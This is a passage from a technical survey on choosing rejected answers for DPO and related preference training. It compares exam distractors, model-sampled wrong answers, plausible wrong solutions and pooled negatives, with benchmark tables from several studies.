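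Hamdan and Yuret call it surprising that "is playing the piano" helps at all, and they do not explain why it does. One possible reason is that the base model gives some options high scores simply because they are common phrases. Both adapters inherit this tendency, and subtracting one log-likelihood from the other cancels part of it. If so, the four-point gain comes from the scoring rule and is not evidence of what the model learned from the piano answer. A DPO model that picks options by its own probabilities might not get the same gain.

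There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison. The same-question answers were drawn at random from the options, so they include easy ones like "sodium" as well as near-misses like "salt water". The adapter trained on unrelated text also had a disadvantage apart from that text being less plausible. It had not been trained on the kind of text used in the test, whereas the same-question and other-question answers came from the same exam as the test's wrong options.

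To see where the probability goes, they took test questions, attached four kinds of answer to each, and measured how training changed the log-likelihoods.

| Answer attached to a test question | Adapter trained on correct answers | Adapter trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | rises | falls |
| The most likely wrong option | falls only a little | rises strongly |
| An answer from another ARC question | falls | rises somewhat |
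| Text from HellaSwag | falls | falls |

Training on correct answers did little to reduce the probability of the strongest distractor. This exposes a weakness of the one-symbol model, in which SFT lowers the most probable wrong answer more than any other. In a real network, "table salt" and "salt water" share a word and a topic, and training on one probably raises the probability of whatever they have in common. The wrong-answer adapter distinguished correct answers from wrong ones much more sharply. It lowered the probability of correct answers to new questions, although its fine-tuning data contained no correct answers.

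### How the score relates to DPO

The DPO optimum derived earlier gives each answer an implied reward of $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. If the two adapters learned their training data perfectly, $s(y)$ would be the same log-ratio, because $p_+$ would equal $\pi_w$ and $p_-$ would equal $\pi_l$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO optimum gives this log-ratio ten times the weight of the reference model's log-probability. A DPO model that reached the optimum would therefore rank the options in nearly the same order as Likra.

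Likra and DPO reach the ratio differently, though. Each Likra adapter learns to match the distribution of the examples it sees by raising their probability. The rejected term in DPO only lowers the probability of an answer, and it acts on the same weights that have to make the chosen answer more likely. Likra trains separate adapters on correct and wrong answers, so the wrong answers can't damage the model that learned the correct ones.

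Likra cannot readily write text because its two adapters are separate. A string can have a high ratio even when both adapters give it a very low probability, so a search for the highest-scoring string might well return nonsense. Hamdan and Yuret therefore tested only on multiple-choice questions, and they suggest using the method to check existing answers. Their results are good evidence that wrong answers to the same question contain a useful signal, but they don't show how much of it DPO would pick up.

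### Plausible wrong solutions in DPO

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested the effect of plausible rejected answers with DPO itself, on mathematics problems whose answers are long worked solutions. Rejected solutions usually come from sampling a model and keeping an attempt with the wrong final answer, but many such attempts are obviously wrong. Di and colleagues instead trained a separate model to write solutions that look right but end in a wrong answer.

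They first trained a reward model to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Then they ran reinforcement learning that favored wrong answers over right ones. A well-formed solution with a wrong answer earned 1 point, plus bonuses for how convincing the reward model and a judge model rated it. A well-formed solution with the right answer earned only the judge's small bonus for the quality of its reasoning. A malformed solution lost a point, because otherwise the model could count as wrong simply by leaving out the answer.

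For DPO, the chosen solutions were correct ones sampled from the model in training, which had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table gives the mean score over seven benchmarks. (These means are recalculated from the individual scores, because the paper's own averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.)

| Rejected solutions | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
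|---|---|---|---|
| none (no DPO) | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| ordinary wrong samples | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| from a generator trained with a judge model only | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Only the plausible solutions improved all three models, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03%, more than the table shows for any model. The advantage over ordinary wrong samples is larger, from 0.9 to 5.0 points, but mostly because training on those samples made the models worse.

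One of the seven benchmarks is the ARC science exam, which none of the training problems resemble. The two models had opposite results on it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.4% when trained with plausible wrong solutions and 85.9% with ordinary wrong samples, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.0% with plausible wrong solutions and 78.5% with ordinary wrong samples.

An ablation tests plausibility more cleanly than the main comparison, which changes both how plausible the rejected solutions are and which model wrote them. In the ablation, the two sets of rejected solutions come from generators trained in almost the same way. Di and colleagues applied DPO directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without the earlier reinforcement learning. The full method raised the mean over the five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 34.5. When they dropped the reward model's bonus, the generator was still trained to produce wrong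 answers but with less pressure to make them convincing, and the mean fell to 32.3, below the starting point.

A language model classified the errors. Ordinary wrong samples mostly contained faulty logic. The plausible solutions mostly contained false facts, misapplied theorems and wrong definitions inside an otherwise coherent argument. An exam distractor like "salt water" is closer to the plausible solutions, since a student who picks it probably has the definition of a compound wrong.

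Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, compared several types of near-miss. They trained on coloured-grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which is unrelated to the science exam also abbreviated ARC. The chosen answer was the correct grid, and the rejected answer was often a corrupted copy of it, for example with the contents shifted or the shapes thinned. After supervised fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model solved 96.25% of 400 puzzles. DPO with each of four families of corruption raised this to 96.5–97.0%, a gain of one to three puzzles. A Llama model improved from 59.4% to 59.8–61.5%. No family was best for every model, and on a harder set of puzzles three of the four slightly lowered a third model's score.

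Yang and colleagues did not try random grids, so their results can't show that near-misses were necessary. But the results suggest that when the rejected answer is close to the right one, exactly how it is wrong has no consistent effect.

### Random and same-question negatives for an encoder

Outside Likra, the most direct comparison of random and same-question wrong answers is in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026), which uses a different type of model. The paper trains an encoder, a model that turns a question and an answer into a vector, so that answers stating the same fact get similar vectors. These vectors are used to detect unreliable answers. If a language model answers a question twenty times and the answers disagree, its main answer is probably wrong.

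Each training example consists of two correct answers and one incorrect answer to the same question, all written by a language model. With $a$, $p$ and $n$ for the vectors of the first correct answer, the second correct answer and the incorrect one, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; a \cdot n - a \cdot p + 0.2\big).$$

It is zero when the two correct answers are more similar to each other than the first is to the incorrect one by at least 0.2. Hoche and colleagues then replaced or removed the incorrect answers and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that the resulting uncertainty score is higher for a randomly picked wrong answer than for a randomly picked right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The figures are means over 18 combinations of model and dataset.

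| Training of the encoder | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| correct pairs only | 0.650 |
| no training | 0.679 |
| incorrect answers from other questions | 0.705 |
| incorrect answers from the same question | 0.759 |

Training on correct pairs alone made the encoder worse, probably because nothing stopped it from making all answers similar. Random negatives gave about a third of the improvement that same-question negatives gave, and on one of the six datasets they did slightly worse than no training. Hoche and colleagues explain that an encoder can often recognise an answer to a different question by its topic, without using the fact it states.

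This also seems to limit learning, because an answer about piano playing soon satisfies the loss's 0.2 margin and then contributes nothing. DPO has a similar effect once the margin is large, because the weight on the pair shrinks.

This encoder does not learn what is true. It correctly gives two phrasings of "the capital of France is Madrid" a similarity of 0.98, because they make the same claim. The ablation is therefore evidence that same-question negatives direct training towards the factual content of an answer, but it does not show whether a language model would then prefer the true answer, since the encoder is not trained to choose between true and false ones.

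### Holding the chosen answer fixed in DPO

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports the main evidence that rejected answers matter little. Its experiments start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that has had supervised fine-tuning. They use open-ended chat prompts, 41,633 from the UltraFeedback dataset and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2. Each prompt has five responses from various sources, which a reward model's scores sort into five grades: best, high, medium, low and worst.

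One series of DPO runs always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one from high quality to the worst. The other series always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one from low quality to the best. The table gives the UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
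| no DPO | no DPO | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| best | high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| best | medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| best | low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| best | worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| high | worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| medium | worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| low | worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

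AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's chat responses to those of a fixed baseline model, with a correction for length. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and GSM8K consists of school math problems. TruthfulQA, the most relevant benchmark here, contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers in a list of true and false ones.

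Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval and 6.1 on TruthfulQA. Changing the rejected response from high to worst quality added 2.9 and 3.5. The paper concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that the quality of the rejected one has no consistent effect. For chat quality, the claim about chosen responses is well supported. In a further experiment, swapping the rejected responses while keeping the chosen ones the same changed the AlpacaEval score by only 0.8 and 1.4 points, while improving the chosen responses and keeping the quality gap the same added 7.1 and 8.7.

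The second half fits Open Assistant 2, where TruthfulQA scores vary between 47.4 and 49.1 in no clear order. It fits UltraFeedback less well, because AlpacaEval, MMLU and IFEval scores rise at every step as the rejected response gets worse, and TruthfulQA is highest with the worst one. On IFEval and GSM8K, the rejected response made slightly more difference than the chosen one (1.4 points on each, compared with 0.9 and 1.1).

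The worst rejected responses gave the best results, including on a test full of plausible falsehoods. This is stronger evidence against the idea that near-misses help than finding no effect would be.

### The chosen and rejected terms over a training run

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* measures what the chosen and rejected answers each contribute during a DPO run. They can be measured separately because the DPO gradient is the sum of a chosen term and a rejected term. The method first collects the fully trained model's responses to prompts it was not trained on. Then, at each saved checkpoint, it computes the dot product between the gradient of the loss on those final responses and one of the two terms. A positive value means that a small step on that term alone would make the final responses more likely.

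Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B were trained on UltraFeedback. On new UltraFeedback prompts, the chosen term drove the models towards their final responses, and the rejected term had no clear effect of this kind. On prompts from a different dataset about similar tasks, the chosen term drove the models towards their final responses early in training, while the rejected term opposed it. Later in training, the rejected term drove the models towards those responses and the chosen term opposed it.

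A term that pulls against the final responses can still help training. When the rejected term was removed early, or the chosen term late, a judge preferred the model's responses less often. The paper interprets the opposing term as regularization that keeps the other term from going too far. It also reports that a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the chosen term to the rejected one scored higher than standard DPO on the models tested.

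The result for new UltraFeedback prompts supports the view that models learn mostly from the chosen answers. This may not hold for multiple-choice tests, even though they usually have the same format as their training questions, because the method looks only at the responses a model writes. A rejected term could widen the gap between "table salt" and "salt water" without changing which of them the model writes. It could also lower the probability of a distractor that the model would never have written but might have picked from a list. This measure would not clearly show either effect.

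### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what "a better rejected answer" means. If a chat prompt asks why table salt is a compound, the best response is clear and correct. A rejected response graded "high" may also be correct and only a little less clear, while one graded "worst" may get the chemistry wrong. As the rejected response improves, the pair differs less in the qualities that training is supposed to teach. By the density-ratio theorem, a quality equally common in chosen and rejected responses receives no reward, so the theory predicts a weaker effect.

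Making an exam distractor more like the correct answer, by contrast, removes irrelevant differences and keeps the relevant one, since the distractor is still false. For both exam and chat data, then, the two answers should differ in what the model is meant to learn and in as little else as possible. In chat data, a reward-model score combines truth with style and helpfulness, so a designer can't use it to determine which of these differs in a given pair. If the worst responses contained more false statements, that would also explain the TruthfulQA result, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* does not report how many they contained.

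Every rejected response in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, even the worst, was written for the prompt it appears with, so the experiments don't test unrelated answers such as "is playing the piano". Their results therefore can't contradict the gap that Hamdan and Yuret found between same-question and unrelated wrong answers.

The finding that the quality of the chosen response matters more than that of the rejected one is less relevant when an answer key fixes the chosen response. It becomes relevant again if a designer expands the correct option into a full explanation, because explanations vary in quality and a better one might well help more than any change to the rejected answer.

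Results differ on how much correct answers contribute. Hamdan and Yuret could leave them out with little effect on performance, but they mattered most in the chat experiments. The difference may come from what each model would already have written. Mistral-7B already gives the correct answers to ARC questions a fairly high likelihood, so training on them adds little. The best of five chat responses, collected from several sources, is more likely to be something the model would not have written itself.

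For DPO on exam questions, the evidence favours near-misses over random wrong answers but gives little idea of the size of the advantage. The 11-point gap between same-question and unrelated text comes from Likra, where the wrong answers have their own adapter and count fully in the score. Di and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used DPO, and their gains over the starting model were mostly around two points or less. None of these studies ran DPO on one set of exam questions with the correct answers fixed, changing only whether the rejected answers came from the same question, came from another question or were unrelated. Hamdan and Yuret's data would be enough for such an experiment. Scoring each trained model both by its own probabilities and by their ratio to the reference model's would also show how much of the gain came from subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities.

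## Wrong answers from the model itself and from elsewhere

Exam writers choose distractors that tempt students, but a language model may make different mistakes. If it does, preference pairs built from the exam's options teach it to avoid answers it would rarely have given.

Suppose a question asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and offers the options Canberra, Perth, Adelaide and Hobart. A model answering without the options gives Sydney a probability of 0.50, Canberra 0.40 and Perth 0.02 (invented numbers). In the one-symbol model from earlier, a step raises the chosen logit by 1 and lowers the rejected logit by 1. If Perth is the rejected answer, the odds of Canberra against Sydney rise from 0.8 to 2.2, entirely because Canberra's logit goes up. The odds would rise to 5.9 if Sydney were the rejected answer, but Sydney is not one of the options.

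Training the model to reject Perth may still help on a multiple-choice test that lists Perth, but it does little for someone who asks the model the question without giving answer choices.

### Sampling wrong answers from the model

To get rejected answers that the model does give, a designer can let it take the exam without the options:

1. Remove the options from each prompt, and drop the questions that make no sense without them.
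2. Sample several answers to each question from the model.
3. Compare each answer with the key.
4. Make a pair from the correct answer and one of the wrong samples.
5. Train on these pairs for a while, then sample again from the updated model.

With eight samples, an answer with probability 0.50 appears at least once 99.6% of the time, and one with probability 0.02 only 15% of the time, so the procedure mostly finds the model's frequent mistakes. Those mistakes change during training, which is why step 5 exists. Once the model stops producing Sydney, it may start producing Melbourne, and a file sampled before training may contain few pairs that reject Melbourne.

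If every sample is correct, the question yields no pair, but the model doesn't need training on that question. If the chosen answer is just "Canberra", copied from the answer key, and the rejected answer is a full sentence from the model, the two differ in length and style as well as correctness. One of the model's own correct samples is a better chosen answer, but there are none for questions the model never gets right.

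Most of the difficulty is in the grading. Without the options, "water" is a true answer to the compound question, but it doesn't match the key. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model screen out questions of this kind. They told it to look for phrases such as "which of the following" and "except", and for questions that ask which option is best. The compound question has none of these features, so the screen might miss it.

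Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, such as "sodium chloride", and it counts an unfinished or badly formatted answer as a factual mistake. A judge model is more reliable when answers are reworded, but it may make the same factual errors as the model it grades.

An exam writer has at least checked that the printed distractors are false, whereas nobody has checked the answers sampled from the model. If the grader wrongly fails an answer that the model gives often, training makes the model less likely to give that correct answer.

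Keeping the options in the prompt avoids most of these problems. The model picks from the list, so grading only requires comparing letters, and its wrong picks show which of the listed distractors it is prone to choose. But the model can then never give a wrong answer that isn't on the list, such as Sydney.

### How strongly a distractor tempts the model

Guo and colleagues kept the options and studied which distractors are worth including. They used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The model writes out its reasoning, picks an option and earns a reward if the pick is correct. As in the letter form of DPO, distractors affect training only through the prompt, by determining which mistakes the model can make.

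They define the strength of a distractor as its share of the model's errors:

$$\hat{s}_j = \frac{\text{number of samples that pick distractor } j}{\text{number of samples that pick any distractor}},$$

or zero if the model makes no errors. They drew eight samples per question. If a model picks "table salt" five times, "salt water" twice and "sodium" once, the strengths are 2/3 for "salt water", 1/3 for "sodium" and 0 for "chlorine". The measure ignores how often the model is wrong, so a single error in eight samples gives the distractor involved a strength of 1.

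In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues reduced 8,004 ten-option training questions from MMLU-Pro to the correct answer and one distractor each. They tested the trained models on 1,413 other questions with all ten options. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Distractor kept in each training question | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| weakest for the model in training | 49.4 | 39.9 |
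| random | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| strongest for the model in training | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| strongest for the other model in this table | 52.3 | 46.9 |
| strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.1 | 46.4 |

Using the weakest distractor instead of a random one lowered scores by 3.1 points on Llama and 6.8 on Qwen2, while using the strongest raised them by only 0.8 and 0.3. Those gains are about eleven and five test questions, which could easily be chance. The weakest distractor is also a rather extreme choice, because eight samples can't cover nine distractors, so it is always one the model never picked. The experiment gives a good reason to avoid such distractors but very little reason to search for the strongest.

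The large loss probably arises because this kind of reinforcement learning compares the eight answers to a question with one another, and if all eight are correct there is no difference in reward to learn from. With the weakest distractors, the share of questions that the model always answered correctly rose quickly, and its responses became shorter. DPO has no such cut-off, since a pair with a weak distractor starts with the same weight as any other. The one-symbol calculation also favours distractors to which the model assigns high probability, but the effect in DPO could be much larger or smaller.

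Guo and colleagues conclude that a model's own errors are the best guide to which distractors to use. The evidence comes mainly from Llama, which did 2.1 points worse with DeepSeek-V3.1's selection than with its own. On Qwen2, the three selections were within 0.6 points of each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a much stronger model and probably makes no errors on many of these questions. Every distractor for those questions would then have zero strength, making the choice among them arbitrary. This would explain why its selection did slightly worse than random on both models.

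### Rewriting the distractors

The same measure can guide the writing of new distractors. Guo and colleagues applied a procedure they call iterative distractor curation to about 10,000 four-option questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The model in training answers each question repeatedly, and the procedure keeps only the distractors that the model picks at least once. A second model writes candidates to replace the others, and the model in training must also pick each of these at least once.

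When all three places are full, a new candidate can replace the weakest distractor if it is stronger. This process runs for seven rounds, and a check discards candidates equivalent to the correct answer. The model had always answered one question about a heart murmur correctly, so the generator wrote descriptions of other murmurs until three of them had misled the model.

The table gives the mean accuracy on five medical tests after reinforcement learning on each version of the questions.

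| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 39.4 | 48.6 |
| original questions | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| options hidden (three variants) | 40.4–40.9 | 50.5–50.9 |
| curated distractors | 42.6 | 51.9 |

The paper's headline gains from curation, 3.2 and 3.3 points, are relative to no training. Relative to training on the original questions, the gains are about 1.7 and 2.4 points. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, but the repeats don't show whether those smaller gains are real. The averages they list for the original questions, 39.3 and 48.6, match the untrained models' scores in the main comparison, so the column may be mislabelled. The curated result was stable across the repeats.

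Two further experiments compare curation with the original questions, and curation gave modest gains in every comparison. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 53.9% on the medical tests after training on the original questions and between 54.8% and 55.3% with curated distractors, depending on which model wrote them. On law questions from MMLU-Pro, the same model rose from 68.3% to 71.1% over three runs, though the test had only about 100 questions.

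The rows with hidden options most closely resemble the sampling procedure described above, because the model makes up its own wrong answers. Hiding the options improved Llama's results by at least a point over the original questions but did not help Qwen2. Curation did better than hiding on both models, but four of the five tests are multiple-choice, which favours training in that format. On PubMedQA, where the model gives short answers, curation did better than all the hidden-option variants on Qwen2 and worse than all of them on Llama.

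The choice of model to write the new distractors made little difference. Averages across four outside generators and the model itself ranged from 41.5% to 42.6% on Qwen2 and from 51.9% to 52.5% on Llama. Changing the model that measured distractor strength mattered even less. Qwen2 did 0.7 points better with its own measurements than with Llama's, and Llama did 0.2 points worse with its own than with Qwen2's. A designer could probably measure strength once with a model of similar ability and reuse the results.

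### When sampled answers add nothing to fine-tuning

A theoretical result gives reason to doubt that on-policy rejected answers are worth the extra effort in DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that when the chosen answers stay fixed and the rejected ones are sampled afresh from the current model at every step, DPO with small $\beta$ is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

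The main step of the argument is short. Near the start of training the margins are small, so every pair has a weight of about one half. The rejected term then pushes down the model's own answers, averaged over how often it gives them, and that average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0,$$

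because the probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are. Only the chosen term remains, along with a smaller correction:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

The first part is the SFT loss. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model.

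The Australian question shows why the two methods agree. In the one-symbol model, an SFT step on "Canberra" raises its logit by 0.60 and lowers Sydney's by 0.50 and Perth's by 0.02. An on-policy designer rejects Sydney in half of the samples and Perth in 2% of them. When a sample says "Canberra", the two sides of the pair are the same and nothing changes. On average the logits move exactly as they do in SFT, but the updates are noisier and the sampling takes extra compute.

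The theorem allows any sample as a rejected answer, even a correct one, whereas the procedure for exam questions discards correct samples. This difference matters only when a question has several correct wordings, because if there is only one correct string, a correct sample is identical to the chosen answer and the pair has no gradient. SFT on "table salt" lowers the probability of "sodium chloride" along with every other answer, and so would unfiltered sampling. If the grader marks "sodium chloride" as correct, the filtered procedure never directly lowers its probability.

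Rejected answers can also affect what the model learns if they are not resampled during training. When a designer samples them from the model once and reuses the file, the rejected term averages to zero only at the first step. After that, it pushes the model away from the answers it used to give. By the density-ratio theorem, such training at $\beta = 0.1$ goes well beyond imitating the chosen answers. Picking the most plausible wrong sample instead of a random one also keeps the rejected term from averaging to zero.

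*What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested the theorem by using the best response to each chat prompt both for SFT and as the fixed chosen response in DPO with freshly sampled rejections. The table gives the UltraFeedback results, with the earlier result for fixed pairs of best and worst responses for comparison.

| Training on the best responses | AlpacaEval | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
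| SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, rejected responses sampled during training | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, worst response rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

The scores in the first two rows are close, as the theorem predicts, although DPO is slightly ahead on every benchmark. The third row is harder to reconcile with the paper's view that rejected responses matter little. With the same chosen responses, training with fixed rejections from other sources did better than SFT on all five benchmarks, by 5.1 points on TruthfulQA, and better than training with fresh samples on all but AlpacaEval. Training settings could explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that rejected answers from elsewhere can contribute something that SFT doesn't.

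The paper mixed a small share of on-policy rejected responses, sampled from the model, into the fixed UltraFeedback data. With high-quality chosen responses, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7. With low-quality chosen responses, AlpacaEval rose by only 1.9 points and TruthfulQA hardly moved. A 20% share gave much the same results as 10%. The fall on TruthfulQA is a reason for caution in factual training, since people often justify on-policy data by its effect on chat scores.

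### When answers from elsewhere work better

Tajwar and colleagues concluded in 2024 that preference training generally works better with on-policy samples. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that whether on-policy samples work better depends on the model. They trained several models with DPO for two rounds, using either pairs of responses from UltraFeedback or pairs sampled from the model itself. PairRM, a preference model, labelled all the pairs.

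Sun and colleagues also had PairRM compare the model's own responses directly with off-policy ones. They expect off-policy data to work better if the model's own responses win less than half of these comparisons. The table shows the share of comparisons the model's own responses won and the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in points, after one round of training.

| Model before the round | Share won by its own responses | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs |
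|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 40% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B after an off-policy round | 66% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after an on-policy round | 58% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| Phi-2 | 23% | +0.2 | −1.6 |

The rule holds in every row except one, where Zephyr's own responses won 58% of the comparisons after an on-policy round, yet off-policy data still worked better. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's samples, which lost to the off-policy responses on a different, length-controlled comparison. The rule also doesn't predict whether training will help at all. Pythia-6.9B, another weak model, got worse in its first round with either kind of data.

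To test whether it mattered which model wrote the responses, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own samples and less than half as much as the UltraFeedback data. After an off-policy round, they added 8.6 points, much more than another round of UltraFeedback did. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model benefits first from variety and later from quality.

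In these experiments the chosen responses changed along with the rejected ones, so a weak model trained on its own samples also had poor examples to imitate. Exam questions avoid this problem because the answer key supplies the chosen answer. But a very weak model may still produce irrelevant or garbled wrong answers, which would be as uninformative as random negatives. The printed distractors would then be the better choice, at least until the model's mistakes become plausible. A designer can check this quickly by reading some of the samples.

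### Letting the current model choose from a pool

A designer can also prepare a pool of wrong answers in advance and use the current model to select among them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, MC-PO, in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*. For each prompt, MC-PO computes the implied reward $r(y)$ of every response in the pool and draws the rejected one with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. The model doesn't need to generate text during training.

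The justification comes from contrastive divergence, an older statistical technique. A probability model that scores responses has to divide by a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for text. Contrastive divergence estimates the sum's gradient from a few samples. Chen and colleagues show that with one sample the loss is exactly the DPO loss, with the sample as the rejected response, and that with several samples it is the softmax loss given earlier. The estimate is best when the samples come from the distribution that the current model implies, so the method favours rejected responses with a high implied reward.

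Chen and colleagues call these hard negatives but, as with the softmax loss, they are the wrong answers whose probability training has lowered least. At the start of training, every response in the pool is equally likely to be selected.

They compared MC-PO with DPO using randomly chosen rejections, on chat prompts with several ranked responses. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs, on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

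| Model | Responses in the pool | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, MC-PO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | from other models | 25.1 | 30.9 | 42.0 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | from other models | 33.7 | 35.8 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | its own | 64.2 | 66.9 | 75.9 | 76.7 |

The large gains on Mistral should be treated with caution because DPO's results varied widely between runs there, with a standard deviation of almost 12 points on Arena-Hard. The gains on the Llama models were about 1 to 4 points. Always selecting the response with the lowest implied reward gave the worst and least stable results.

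Chen and colleagues found that pairing the chosen response with every rejected one worked less well than selecting among them. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took four times as long and reached only 34.2% on AlpacaEval. MC-PO's results also got worse when they removed the best rejected responses from the pool. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found the opposite pattern, with the worst rejected responses producing the best models. However, removing responses also made MC-PO's pool smaller, which may have contributed to its worse results.

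The distractors of an exam question are a ready-made pool, and computing three short probabilities costs very little. For this purpose the model's actual probabilities seem a better guide than the implied reward, since they identify tempting distractors from the first step. The pool should not contain trivial variants of the correct answer, however. When Chen and colleagues always rejected a copy of the chosen response with two tokens swapped, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 1.1%. (A later section discusses why very similar pairs are dangerous.)

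### Rejected answers in factuality training

Developers who want chat models to make fewer false statements need rejected answers but have no answer key. An early method, FactTune by Tian and colleagues, ranked generated responses by their estimated factuality and penalised the less factual ones. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) instead add false answers to existing preference data in their method, F-DPO (*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*).

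Existing preference data can be misleading because people often prefer a confident answer to a true one. Chaduvula and colleagues give the example of an annotator who prefers an elaborate answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain "Canberra". They had GPT-4o-mini label each response in about 80,000 preference pairs as factual or not, and swapped the two responses when the chosen one was false and the rejected one true. They also had a language model insert plausible false claims into correct responses to create more rejected answers. After balancing the kinds of pair, they had 45,000 pairs for training.

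F-DPO also changes the loss for pairs in which only the rejected answer is false. It subtracts a constant, 100 in the main experiments, from the growth in the log-odds before multiplying by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this would raise the starting weight of such a pair from one half to almost 1 and keep it there for nearly all of training, so easy pairs would no longer get the lower weight they usually do.

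On the TruthfulQA task of picking the one true answer from a list, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after standard DPO, 58.5% after F-DPO and 39.3% after supervised fine-tuning on factual responses. So training with a loss that used false answers worked much better here than training the model to imitate true ones, which fits Hamdan and Yuret's results on exam questions.

On Chaduvula and colleagues' own test prompts, the share of responses with noticeable factual errors fell from 8.0% with standard DPO to 3.6% with corrected labels alone, and to 0.8% with both corrected labels and the new loss. GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data and also judged these responses, so a model that learned GPT-4o-mini's errors would look accurate on this test. However, the judge's scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), and the TruthfulQA multiple-choice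 result doesn't depend on the judge's scores.

Standard DPO and F-DPO used the same 45,000 training pairs, so the difference between their results comes from the corrected labels and the new loss. Chaduvula and colleagues did not train a model without the inserted falsehoods, so their results don't show whether an edited copy of a true answer teaches more than a false answer some model wrote unprompted. Exam questions would suit that experiment well, because a designer could write a correct explanation for each answer, make one rejected version by inserting the claim behind a printed distractor, and take another from the model's own failed attempts.

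## When the model learns surface cues instead of facts

The density-ratio theorem implies that DPO rewards any feature more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, even features unrelated to truth, such as length, topic or authorship. But the theorem describes the optimum, and real training stops well short of it, so the order in which the model learns features also matters.

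### How a cue can get ahead of the facts

A simplified linear model shows what determines the order. Suppose an answer's log-ratio is a weighted sum of features,

$$\Delta(y)=\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x,y),$$

where $\phi_j$ is 1 if the answer has feature $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $w_j$ start at zero because the model starts equal to the reference model. All pairs then count equally, and the first training step changes $w_j$ in proportion to

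$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_j(x,y_w)-\phi_j(x,y_l)\big],$$

which is the share of chosen answers with the feature minus the share of rejected answers with it.

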